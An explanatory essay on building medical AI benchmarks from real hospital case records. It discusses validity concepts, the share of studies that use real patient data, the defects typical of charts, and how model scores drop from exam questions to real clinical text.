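# Building AI benchmarks from validated real case records

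## What it means to build a benchmark from case records

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Medical benchmarks for large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) mostly consist of exam questions or cases invented for the test. A benchmark can instead use case records, the documents people write while they handle a real case, such as a hospital chart or the file of a death investigation. These records have gaps, entries that contradict each other, and abbreviations that people outside a particular ward may not understand. Benchmark builders need a validated source, meaning one whose reliability someone has measured. They then have to turn the records into questions, settle the right answers, and decide how many of the records' flaws to keep.

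An invented case shows what is at stake. As an exam vignette, a short case description written for teaching or testing, it might run like this:

> A 68-year-old man who takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation comes to the emergency department with two days of black stools and dizziness. Six days ago his doctor prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. His INR is 6.8. What is the most likely cause of the raised INR?

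The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in a patient like this on warfarin. The answer is that the antibiotic has strengthened the warfarin's effect. The question requires knowledge of one drug interaction, and the text contains everything relevant and almost nothing else.

The same man's chart might contain these entries:

- Triage nurse, 23:40: dizzy since this morning, denies bleeding.
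- Medication list, carried over from an admission eight months ago: apixaban 5 mg twice daily. No warfarin.
- Laboratory, 00:55: INR 6.8. Tube underfilled, suggest repeat. (There is no repeat on file.)
- Junior doctor, 02:10: black stools x2 days. On warfarin per wife. Recent abx for UTI, ?name.
- Pharmacy technician, 09:15: pt says he stopped his blood thinner last month.

The pharmacology is the same as before, but the model now also has to establish what happened, including which blood thinner the man takes, if any. Apixaban rarely pushes the INR as high as 6.8, which favours the wife's account, unless the underfilled tube inflated the number. Nobody wrote down which antibiotic it was, and some interact with warfarin much more than others. A careful reader might answer "probably warfarin plus an antibiotic, but repeat the test and ring the pharmacy", or might decline to name a cause.

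### From exam question to chart

Several other kinds of source lie between these two. In rough order of distance from practice, farthest first:

| Source | Whose case is it? | Who wrote the text, and what for |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | Nobody's | An examiner, to test a point of knowledge |
| Authored vignette | Nobody's, or a composite | A clinician, to pose a realistic problem |
| Model-generated record | Nobody's | A language model, to imitate a chart |
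| Published case report | A real patient's | Doctors, afterwards, to instruct readers of a journal |
| Rewritten real record | A real patient's | Hospital staff, then a benchmark builder or a model |
| Unedited real record | A real patient's | Hospital staff, during the case, to get the work done |

The standard example of the first row is MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Models now score about 99% on it, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). For the second row, Gong, Bang and colleagues describe two examples in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. CSEDB has 2,069 clinical vignettes, and OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 simulated health conversations with marking criteria from 262 physicians.

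A generated record can look just like a real chart even when exam question writers chose its diagnoses and findings. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) built 1,268 patients from 5,602 questions in the style of medical board exams. A language model extracted the diagnoses and findings from each question. A program then matched them to standard medical codes and grouped questions that could plausibly concern one person. With the diagnoses fixed, the model wrote a story connecting them. One patient, built from three questions about three different men, has a perforated appendix, a diabetic crisis eight months later and respiratory failure in month sixteen. Physicians asked to tell these records from real charts were right 53% of the time, close to chance.

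Other generators produce data that is more visibly artificial. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) discusses a benchmark that started from Synthea, a program that uses rules to simulate patients, and warns that such data can have less variety, simpler patterns of missing data and demographic fields that are too clean.

A published case report has the reverse problem. The patient was real, but the author knew the outcome before writing and can leave out details that did not point to it. Journals also tend to favor unusual cases.

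The boundary between the last two rows is blurred. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) rewrites its records, using a chain of models to turn real cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records, into simulated patients for set scenarios. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an unedited record. Its 100 tasks come from e-consults, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who reads the patient's chart and writes back. The model under test works in a record derived from a real Stanford chart. To protect privacy, the builders shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted some clinical values, and they checked with physicians that the clinical meaning was preserved. Privacy rules make it hard to release a completely unaltered record outside the hospital, so in practice "unedited" can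 only mean that nobody has tidied the clinical content.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Closeness to practice is one of several virtues a test can have, and the terms for the others come from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks from all fields, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For example, the task could be to answer "what raised the INR?" for each of two hundred charts like the one above, and the metric could be one point for each right answer. The scorer compares the model's output with the *reference answer*, which here is "warfarin and an interacting antibiotic".

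*Reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If two trained readers review a patient's chart separately and both record "warfarin", their agreement is evidence of reliability. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa adjust for the agreement expected by chance. A reliable answer can still be wrong, since both readers may have relied on the same outdated medication list.

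*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a model can pass the vignette by remembering one fact about one antibiotic, the vignette has low construct validity as a test of "clinical reasoning".

*Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores correlate with an outside measure of the same ability. Vignette questions would have criterion validity if models that did well on them also did well on the matching patient charts. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) checked MedQA this way in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* and found only a modest correlation.

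*Content validity* is how well a benchmark covers the ability it is meant to measure. Two hundred cases of bleeding would make a poor test of emergency medicine as a whole, however good each case was. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how people evaluate AI agents, describes the usual problem as covering only the part of an ability that is easy to measure.

*Ecological validity*, as most people now use the term, is how closely test conditions resemble those in which someone will use the ability. Giving the model the whole chart, including the stale list, makes for higher ecological validity than giving it the vignette.

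Since the psychologist Samuel Messick's work in the late 1980s, test theorists have treated construct validity as the overall concept and the other types of validity as kinds of evidence for it, as Alaa and colleagues explain. A benchmark built from real charts has a good claim to ecological validity, but that is only part of the evidence for construct validity, and its builder still has to provide the rest.

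Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the last term, "ecological validity", used it much more narrowly, for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as an image on the retina, and the object in the world that the cue indicates. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how its meaning shifted towards another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, in which a researcher first says which situations the results should apply to and then samples test situations from among them. As *Keep it real* recounts, Brunswik complained that psychologists sampled people to represent the wider population but generally did not sample their stimuli and tasks that way.

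Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context they have in mind instead of appealing to "the real world." The same advice applies to benchmarks. "Adults whom an emergency department admitted overnight with bleeding" names a context from which a builder can draw a sample of charts, while "real records" does not. Charts chosen because they were easy to get are a convenience sample, even if they are genuine. Few builders of any kind of benchmark sample from a defined context. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% used random sampling even in part, and 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling.

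### How often researchers have used real records

The figure that later papers repeat is 5%. It comes from *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 519 studies that appeared between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% of them had tested a model on real patient care data; the rest used exam questions, vignettes or questions that experts had written. (The number has travelled loosely. Gong and colleagues attach it to 761 studies, and the MedHELM paper gave it in 2026 in the present tense.)

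Alaa and colleagues reported a very different number in 2025. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years used benchmarks based on medical exams, and 40% used hospital data.

Most of the gap probably comes from which papers each team counted. The 5% review included any study that tested a language model on a health care task, in a period that covers the first rush of ChatGPT papers, and 44.5% of its studies tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Alaa and colleagues searched PubMed for open-access papers from a five-year period, found 361 and kept the 100 most cited. Their period began before ChatGPT, when language models in medicine were more often used to process hospital text, and a paper that uses hospital data may well attract more citations than one that tests a chatbot on a specialty exam. The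 two teams also classified papers differently. The earlier reviewers worked from titles and abstracts, with GPT-4 as a second reader, and read the methods section only when the two disagreed, so they could have missed patient data that an abstract left out. Alaa and colleagues read abstracts and methods. The category behind their 60% included expert-written vignettes and simulated patients as well as exams.

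Both counts are now old. The best replacement comes from *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to help sort 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025. About 23% of the studies (1,048) used real patient data, while 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Reviews of single specialties found similar shares. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* reports 24.1% of 187 studies, with another 25.7% too vague about their data to classify, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports 32% of only 31 studies. Roughly a quarter seems a fair estimate for today. It is harder to say how much of the rise from 5% is real, because the periods overlap and the sorting rules differ.

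These figures all count studies, and a study in which one hospital tests one model on its own charts doesn't give others a benchmark to run. There is less evidence about benchmarks themselves. Gong and colleagues found 39 medical benchmarks up to August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as hybrids, but the "practice" group includes HealthBench and CSEDB, whose cases are simulated or authored. Across all fields, Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. Their categories were hard to apply consistently. When second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. There are signs that medical benchmarks are moving toward real records. Of the 13 new benchmarks the MedHELM team created for its suite, 12 draw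 on electronic health records (patients' digital charts, which contain free-text notes and structured tables). But 14 of the suite's 37 datasets are private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the data out of model training.

### Two separate choices

Building a benchmark from case records involves two decisions that are easy to confuse, using real cases and leaving their defects in. A builder could take the bleeding man's actual chart but remove its defects by correcting the medication list and filling in the name of the antibiotic before asking the question. A builder could also invent a patient and put an outdated medication list in the file.

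Using real cases gives a benchmark the illnesses that actually occur, in the combinations in which they occur, along with mistakes that no author would have thought of. It also brings privacy rules and restricted access. Leaving the defects in the records forces the model to work out the facts for itself, but it can also make the reference answer unreliable. Park and colleagues object that when a model fails on a real chart, it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart was incomplete.

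Some researchers doubt that the choices can be separated. According to the MedHELM paper, health records contain ambiguities, inconsistencies and shorthand that synthetic data "likely cannot replicate". If so, the only way to get realistic defects is to use real cases. The 53% result from Park and colleagues is some evidence against this, but weaker than it seems, because a physician can find a record plausible even if it lacks the contradictions that a busy ward produces. A low score on messy real charts doesn't by itself show whether the cases or the mess lowered it, so finding out requires a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

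## What case records contain that written test questions leave out

Unlike an exam question, which one author writes for one kind of reader, a hospital chart has many authors, who write at different times to hand over a patient, order a drug or bill for care. Most defects in charts come from these differences in author, timing and purpose, and the cause of a defect often indicates how a model has to handle it.

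### Scattered facts and copied text

In most US record software, each author writes a new note for every encounter, so the story of one illness can be spread over hundreds of notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured this scatter by how many notes a reader has to open to find 500 words of new text. For telephone notes, which average 42 new words each, the number is about a dozen. If only a telephone note mentions the bleeding man's antibiotic, a model has to find that note among all the others, and keep looking when the obvious notes don't mention it.

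Clinicians deal with scattered information by pasting yesterday's note into today's and editing it, so that everything relevant stays in the latest document. In 104 million notes from Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, Steinkamp and colleagues found that 50.1% of the words repeated text already in the same patient's record. They counted only matches of at least ten words in a row, so they missed paraphrases, though shared templates may have inflated the figure. They think copying is a sensible response to badly designed software and that a ban would scatter information further. The repeated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, but part of that rise may be an artefact, because the data began in 2015 and the earliest notes had little earlier text to match.

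Better evidence of a rise comes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon, where the software logs the origin of every character. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found that copied text grew from 42% of resident doctors' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against laboratory results, scan reports, orders and the log of drugs given. The reviewer found at least one error in 86% of the notes, and an average of about three per note. One note included "No new imaging", carried over from two days before, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours.

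Copying doesn't explain all of these errors. Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was getting, and omissions were no more common in notes with more copied text. Only out-of-date statements were more common in those notes. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an out-of-date statement, from about 100 hours of observing surgical teams at a US teaching hospital. A resident recorded the removal of a feeding tube in a note, but text copied from the previous day, higher up in the same note, still listed the tube as in place. The resident found it "quite tedious" to check every line each time.

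Because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, a note's date is a poor guide to the age of its text, and a model that relies on the latest note will sometimes pick the oldest information. The model has to trace each statement to its first appearance and count repeated copies of a claim as one. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on AI in critical care, argues that software should give heavily duplicated notes less weight or abstain. The problem may shrink as AI takes over note-writing. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), emergency notes written with AI assistance had less copied-forward text, but the study did not check the notes' accuracy.

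### Notes that disagree with tables

Contradictions often start when staff have to enter the same fact in several places. A nurse in *Optimizing clinical documentation in virtual hospitals* (2026) describes taking a phone call, documenting it in the record, telling the manager and then remembering there was also a spreadsheet. Another worries that slightly different wording in two systems becomes misinformation.

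A hospital chart stores information mainly in notes and in tables of laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions and so on. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the two disagree. It compared 105 notes with 13 tables from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC database that covers intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. An annotator read each note and picked out every entry that could be checked against a table, such as "WBC 10.0" (a white blood cell count) or "Vancomycin was started." A search tool suggested matching items in the database, and the annotator wrote a query with the value, unit and time from the note. If the query returned nothing, the annotator dropped its conditions one at a time to find which had failed. An entry was labelled "consistent" only if everything matched, with a day's leeway on either side where the note gave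 a vague time. Other entries were labelled "inconsistent" rather than "false" because either the note or the table could be wrong.

The same group followed this with EHR-ReasonCon, a dataset that adds statements requiring interpretation. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note that mentions anaemia. The annotator has to look up the haemoglobin results and decide whether they support it. Two annotators reviewed each note separately, then settled their differences, with physicians' help on hard cases. Their agreement on the labels was 0.888.

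| | EHRCon | EHR-ReasonCon |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 4,101 | 8,042 |
| Inconsistent entries | 1,168 (28%) | 2,195 (27%) |
| Share inconsistent in discharge summaries | 38% | 42% |
| Share inconsistent in physician notes | 20% | 16% |
| Share inconsistent in nursing notes | 21% | 17% |
| Inconsistencies involving time | 56% | 50% |

Both datasets appear to use the same 105 notes, since the counts and average lengths are identical, so their overall shares may not be independent confirmation of the same fact. Discharge summaries do worst, perhaps because doctors write them at the end of a stay, looking back. About half of the discrepancies in EHR-ReasonCon were conflicts between a note and a table. The rest were statements with no evidence in the tables.

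Recorded times cause the most trouble. In EHRCon, 58% of the time mismatches were differences of one hour, which Kwon and colleagues suspect the software caused. These made up about a third of all inconsistencies. People also introduce errors, since a doctor may see a patient at nine and not finish the note until four. An hour doesn't matter for many questions, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether a nurse drew blood before or after giving a drug. A model has to judge how exact a time needs to be, and ideally notice when every time in a table is off by the same amount.

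Names are a smaller obstacle. Clinicians write "Temp", "White Count" or the brand name "Tylenol" where the database has "Temperature", "White Blood Cells" and "Acetaminophen", which is partly why the annotators needed their search tool. Abbreviations with several meanings are harder. "PT" can mean physiotherapy, a clotting test or the patient, and all three could appear in the bleeding man's chart. A model has to use the surrounding text, and sometimes the habits of the ward, to tell which one the writer meant.

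Older models did poorly at the comparison. Kwon and colleagues defined recall as the share of all annotated entries that a system picked out and labelled correctly. On EHRCon, GPT-3.5 reached 10% when asked to do the comparison directly and 61% when they split the work into eight steps. Giving it the right entries to check raised recall to 76% on a subset of the notes, and doing most of the remaining steps for it raised this to 93%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the things to compare and converting free text into a table. On EHR-ReasonCon, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a set of search tools had a recall of 73% to 80%, depending on the type of note, under the more lenient of two marking schemes and 65% to 73% under the stricter one. The most common error for all four models compared was reaching a conclusion before collecting enough evidence. The best models of late 2026 are much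 stronger than any of these and would probably score higher.

The rate in a working hospital could be higher or lower than 28%. The curators of MIMIC-III altered the data before release to protect patients, and the EHRCon paper warns that this can create inconsistencies that were never in the original charts. Conversely, the EHR-ReasonCon paper warns that preprocessed data may not capture the complexity of real errors. The researchers also removed past history and future plans from the notes because the tables don't cover them, although outdated histories probably contain some of the worst contradictions.

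### Missing entries

Notes written on a busy ward can leave out important information as well as the irrelevant details an exam writer would omit. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared what people said on 135 filmed surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with what the intern wrote down. Of 1,230 points that clinicians judged important to the patient's progress, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and omitted 28.3%. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between interns, and more experienced interns did no better. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared notes with recordings of 49 visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and also found that most notes omitted some aspect of the visit.

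Case records tend to include measurements but leave out plans. *Evaluating Improvement in the Documentation of Patient Progress Notes* (2025), an audit against a set standard, found vital signs in 97% of notes but requests for new investigations in 2.2%. Every note in the audit's first round lacked something the standard required, partly because the standard was demanding.

A missing entry in a patient's chart doesn't always mean "no", but it is sometimes informative. Nurses normally sign for each dose of a drug, so a blank in that log is decent evidence that the patient missed a dose. But a symptom missing from a hurried ward-round note may just have gone unrecorded. To tell these cases apart, a model needs information about who fills in each part of the chart, and when.

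### Text written for payment or legal protection

In 1995 the US government agency that runs Medicare began to tie payment to what doctors documented, and many notes are still written to justify payment. "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less", one surgeon told Lee and colleagues. Another had built a template to satisfy every financial and legal rule, and complained that a skin examination counts only if it appears as a separate item. Software templates can fill in the findings of a normal examination before the doctor has examined the patient.

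*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) checked how accurate doctors' notes were. Observers followed nine emergency residents through 180 patient visits with audio recorders and checklists, and the residents believed the study was about how they used their time. The observers could confirm 53.2% of the body systems that the doctors recorded examining, and 38.5% of those they recorded asking about. The researchers counted the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, the second figure was 54.2%.

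The unconfirmed entries were mostly for examinations of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, the observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded abdominal or genitourinary examinations, but 27 of 33 recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. The sample is small, and three of the original twelve doctors withdrew once they learned the study's real purpose. Still, the results suggest that a model should give more weight to an examination that bears on the complaint than to a long list of normal findings elsewhere in the body.

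Text that protects the doctor is harder to study. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, a US survey by Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), some patients said that notes recorded discussions of risks, or decisions by the patient, that had never taken place. Of the 356 very serious mistakes the researchers classified, 24 concerned such conversations. A standard sentence about informed consent therefore gives a model only weak evidence of what the doctor explained.

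### Tidy records in training and in tests

Physicians notice the disorder in real records and mark it down. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, generated patient records from medical reference works, with no real patient as a starting point, and asked senior physicians to rate them alongside real ones. One physician called the treatment plan in a real record "very chaotic" and noted that someone had "stopped drug for 3 days but didn't say which drug". Out of 5, the generated records averaged 4.00 for completeness and the real ones 3.15. For consistency the gap was small, 3.90 against 3.70. (The paper also has a second set of ratings, ten per source, in which consistency is equal. The generated records come out ahead on completeness in both.)

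When the physicians guessed which records a person had written, they mistook 25% of the real ones for AI output. Lai and colleagues think the physicians read gaps and messy formatting as signs of a machine. The same habit may have helped Park and colleagues' generated charts pass as real.

Tidy records are useful for training. Each generated record links symptoms, history and test results to a diagnosis, and a model can learn that link without also learning from what someone left out. Lai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on their generated records, and its score on a sample of 200 MedQA questions rose from 61% to 85%. Training on real records gave 83.5%. But MedQA consists of exam questions, which are also tidy, so the gain shows that generated records help a model answer questions of that kind. Lai and colleagues name "idealization bias" as their main limitation and call for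 studies of how models trained on such data perform on noisy clinical records.

When the records in a test are tidy, the model doesn't have to deal with missing information. If every record states which drug the patient stopped, the test can't distinguish a model that would have asked for the drug's name from one that would have guessed it.

### Documentation ambiguity and clinical ambiguity

The bleeding man's chart doesn't make clear which blood thinner he takes. This is *documentation ambiguity*, uncertainty caused by an incomplete, scattered or contradictory record. The question has a definite answer, which his pharmacy probably has on record and a better chart would include.

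*Clinical ambiguity* is uncertainty that remains when the record is clear, because the question has several defensible answers. Suppose a complete and accurate chart shows that the patient takes warfarin, that an antibiotic raised his INR, and that the bleeding has stopped. His doctor still has to decide when to restart a blood thinner. Restarting early risks another bleed and waiting risks a stroke, so good doctors would choose different dates even if they had more documents.

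Some phrases are ambiguous both because the writer left out a detail and because their meaning depends on judgement. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* (2025), which describes a model trained to extract findings from heart scan reports, attributes many of the apparent errors in its worst cases to the human annotators, who may have had trouble with phrases such as "there is no significant atrial enlargement". The doctor who wrote the report knew whether the atrium was slightly enlarged or normal and could have written it down. But the point at which an enlargement becomes significant is partly a matter of judgement, and two cardiologists looking at the same images could disagree about it.

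### What a reader can recover from the chart

How researchers found an error is a fair guide to whether a reader of the chart could find it. Grattan and colleagues compared copied text with other parts of the same record, and the EHRCon annotators compared notes with tables. A careful professional with the same access could have caught the same errors, and could often have worked out which version was right. For example, the log of drugs given is better evidence of what a patient received than the plan is, and scan reports show whether there was new imaging. With patience and some knowledge of the ward, a reader can also work out most abbreviations and piece together most scattered facts. People do these tasks every day, so a model that fails at them is failing at ordinary work.

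Sometimes a professional can see the problem in a case record but can't solve it with the record alone. A chart may not show which drug a patient stopped taking for three days, or what a bleeding patient's INR would have been if the tube had been filled properly. The competent response is to name the missing fact and say how to get it, so a benchmark that keeps such cases needs a way to give credit for that answer.

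Other errors leave no trace in the record. Only a camera revealed the nausea that the intern had recorded as absent, and only observers in the room noticed the examinations that weren't done. Patients catch some of these errors. Of 22,889 patients who had read their visit notes, 21% told Bell and colleagues that they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The reported mistakes included notes about the wrong patient and the wrong eye listed for an operation. In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (2023), half of the mental health patients reported an error. These are patients' own judgements, and only 22% of those Bell and colleagues invited responded, so patients with a complaint may be overrepresented.

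A surgeon told Lee and colleagues about finding a note that described a wound as closed with staples, though the surgeon never uses staples on skin. The line had been carried over from another note, and the surgeon had no time to correct it and didn't tell the note's author. If someone builds a test question about the wound closure from that chart, the reference answer will be "staples", and a model will have to repeat the mistake to be marked correct.

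## Whether models score differently on real records

Scattered facts, copied text and missing entries ought to make a real chart harder for a model than an exam question about the same illness. Published scores seem to fit this expectation, since some models that answer 70% to 90% of exam questions correctly score below 50% on real clinical text. But the two kinds of test usually differ in other ways, such as whether the model gets a list of answers to choose from.

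### Matching exam questions to real notes

The most direct comparison is the MedQA experiment by Alaa and colleagues, who tested whether a model that answers an exam question correctly can apply the same knowledge to real patients. They classed the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical vocabulary. Then they searched the records of a large academic medical center for doctors' progress notes that listed the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where the doctor writes down conclusions and next steps. They paired each question with ten of these notes, so a question with the answer "warfarin" would be paired with notes on ten patients whose doctors had put warfarin in the plan.

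For each model they calculated its accuracy on the exam, its accuracy on the notes, and a third quantity:

α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

α is the model's accuracy on only those notes whose exam question it answered correctly. If the exam perfectly predicted performance in practice, α would be close to 1.

| Model | MedQA | Real notes | α | Notes whose exam question it got wrong |
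|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues report the first three columns of figures, and the last is calculated from them. Every question has ten notes, so a model's accuracy on all the notes is a weighted average of α and its accuracy on the remaining notes, with its MedQA score as the weight on α. For PMY MedLlama, accuracy on the remaining notes is therefore (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.09. The results are approximate because the inputs have two decimal places.

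Every model scored lower on the notes than on the MedQA exam, by between 6 points (Llama 3) and 43 points (GPT-4). The ranking also changed. Llama 3 ranked second to last on the exam but first on the notes. Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 led on the exam, but their table puts PMY MedLlama ahead of it.

Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.04 for these seven models, so the paper overstates the correlation by calling it "modest". This measure compares two orderings, and runs from 1 when they are identical, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when one reverses the other. Leaving out GPT-4 raises it to 0.12. But seven models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The usual 95% interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one.

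It is more informative to compare α with the last column than with overall accuracy on the notes, because overall accuracy already includes the cases that α covers, which shrinks the difference. Alaa and colleagues compare α with overall accuracy, find it only slightly higher, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct decision on a real case. The last column shows a larger difference for most of these models. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the matching notes right after a correct exam answer and about 9% after a wrong one. Biomerge, JSL MedLlama and Orpomed show gaps of around 30 points, while GPT-4 shows almost none. For most of these models, then, correct exam answers did tend to go with correct decisions on the matching real cases, although far from reliably. Part of the link may come from common diagnoses being easier in both settings.

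GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Those cases were probably scored as wrong, in which case its score of 0.28 doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, because notes leave out information.

At least three things besides the state of the notes could explain the drop from exam to notes. First, MedQA lists the possible answers, unlike the notes, and Alaa and colleagues think this is a likely explanation. They found that every model's accuracy on MedQA fell as the number of answer choices rose. Second, as they acknowledge, the exam questions and notes are only loosely matched. An exam question might ask which drug explains a patient's bleeding, while a matching note says only "continue warfarin". Recovering that line from the rest of the note is a different task. Third, when the answer is a drug, the doctor's choice may be one of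 several good ones, so a model can lose a point for a reasonable alternative.

Alaa and colleagues also checked how well MedQA covers clinical practice. They sorted its questions and the real notes into 15 kinds of clinical scenario, and used a program to count the medical concepts in each text. MedQA leaned towards diagnosis and had relatively few questions about treatment. The real notes contained many more concepts, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision. They suggest that these irrelevant concepts distracted the models, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing them and running the models again.

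### Low averages over many tasks

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 87 tasks and 138,472 test samples from 59 existing datasets of clinical text. Sixty-eight tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Thirty-five tasks are in English, 16 in Chinese and 14 in Spanish, and the other 22 are in Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian and Portuguese. The tasks range from triage and diagnosis to billing codes.

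Of the 95 models that Wu and colleagues tested, the best at following bare instructions was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, scored 44.2. It had scored 92 on US licensing exam questions, and Wu and colleagues call the discrepancy "sobering". (The hospital group's press release, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, pairs the 92 with the 44.8 as if one model had earned both. The slip makes little difference to the size of the gap.)

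The average hides an enormous spread between types of task. These are the best scores any model achieved on each type, again without worked examples:

| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 |
| Sorting a text into categories | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | 49.4 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | 48.5 |
| Summarizing | 34.7 |
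| Extracting events with their details | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 |

All eight task types use real clinical text, so using real text can't explain why one score is nine times another. The models did well when they could pick from a few fixed labels and badly when they had to produce an exact code or a passage of prose. A licensing exam doesn't include tasks such as coding a tumour report, so comparing 92 with 44 mostly means comparing one task with a mixture of others. With fewer coding tasks, BRIDGE's average would have been higher even if the records were the same.

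The scoring rules differ as well. Wu and colleagues averaged each task's main metric, and they list the inconsistency between metrics as a limitation. Automatic scores for summaries typically measure overlap with one reference text, so a good summary in different words loses points. A score of 35 for summaries therefore doesn't mean that 65% of them were bad.

Scores on BRIDGE also depended heavily on the instructions. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen worked examples to the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. The records and questions stayed the same, so messy text does not explain the gain of nearly 12 points. The model had lost those points because the original prompt didn't convey the annotators' conventions, such as which words to include when marking a symptom. Telling models to reason step by step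 helped only 11 of them, and only slightly.

BRIDGE also contains one nearly controlled comparison, but it is between languages. RuMedNLI is a full Russian translation of the English dataset MedNLI, and every model did better on the English version. The clinical content is the same in both, so the difference must come from the translation or the models' weaker Russian.

The newest scores are only a little higher. The public leaderboard *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, had grown to 107 models by April 2026, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B ranked first with 46.7. The leaderboard is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was still second and GPT-4o fifth, and both have long been superseded. Some of the datasets contain protected patient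 data, and Wu and colleagues explain that they could run only models available inside systems that meet US health privacy rules. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better, particularly on coding.

### Real patients, one test result at a time

MIMIC-CDM (short for "clinical decision making") is a better match for licensing exams, which largely test diagnosis. It contains MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 real patients who came to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

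The model begins with only the history of the present illness. It then asks for a physical examination, particular blood tests or a scan, receives the result from the patient's record, and carries on until it is ready to name a diagnosis and a treatment. In a second version, the model gets everything relevant at once and only has to name the diagnosis. The builders ran three open models from 2023 on both:

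| Model | Asks for information step by step | Gets all of it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.5% | 58.8% |
| OASST | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| WizardLM | 53.9% | 65.1% |

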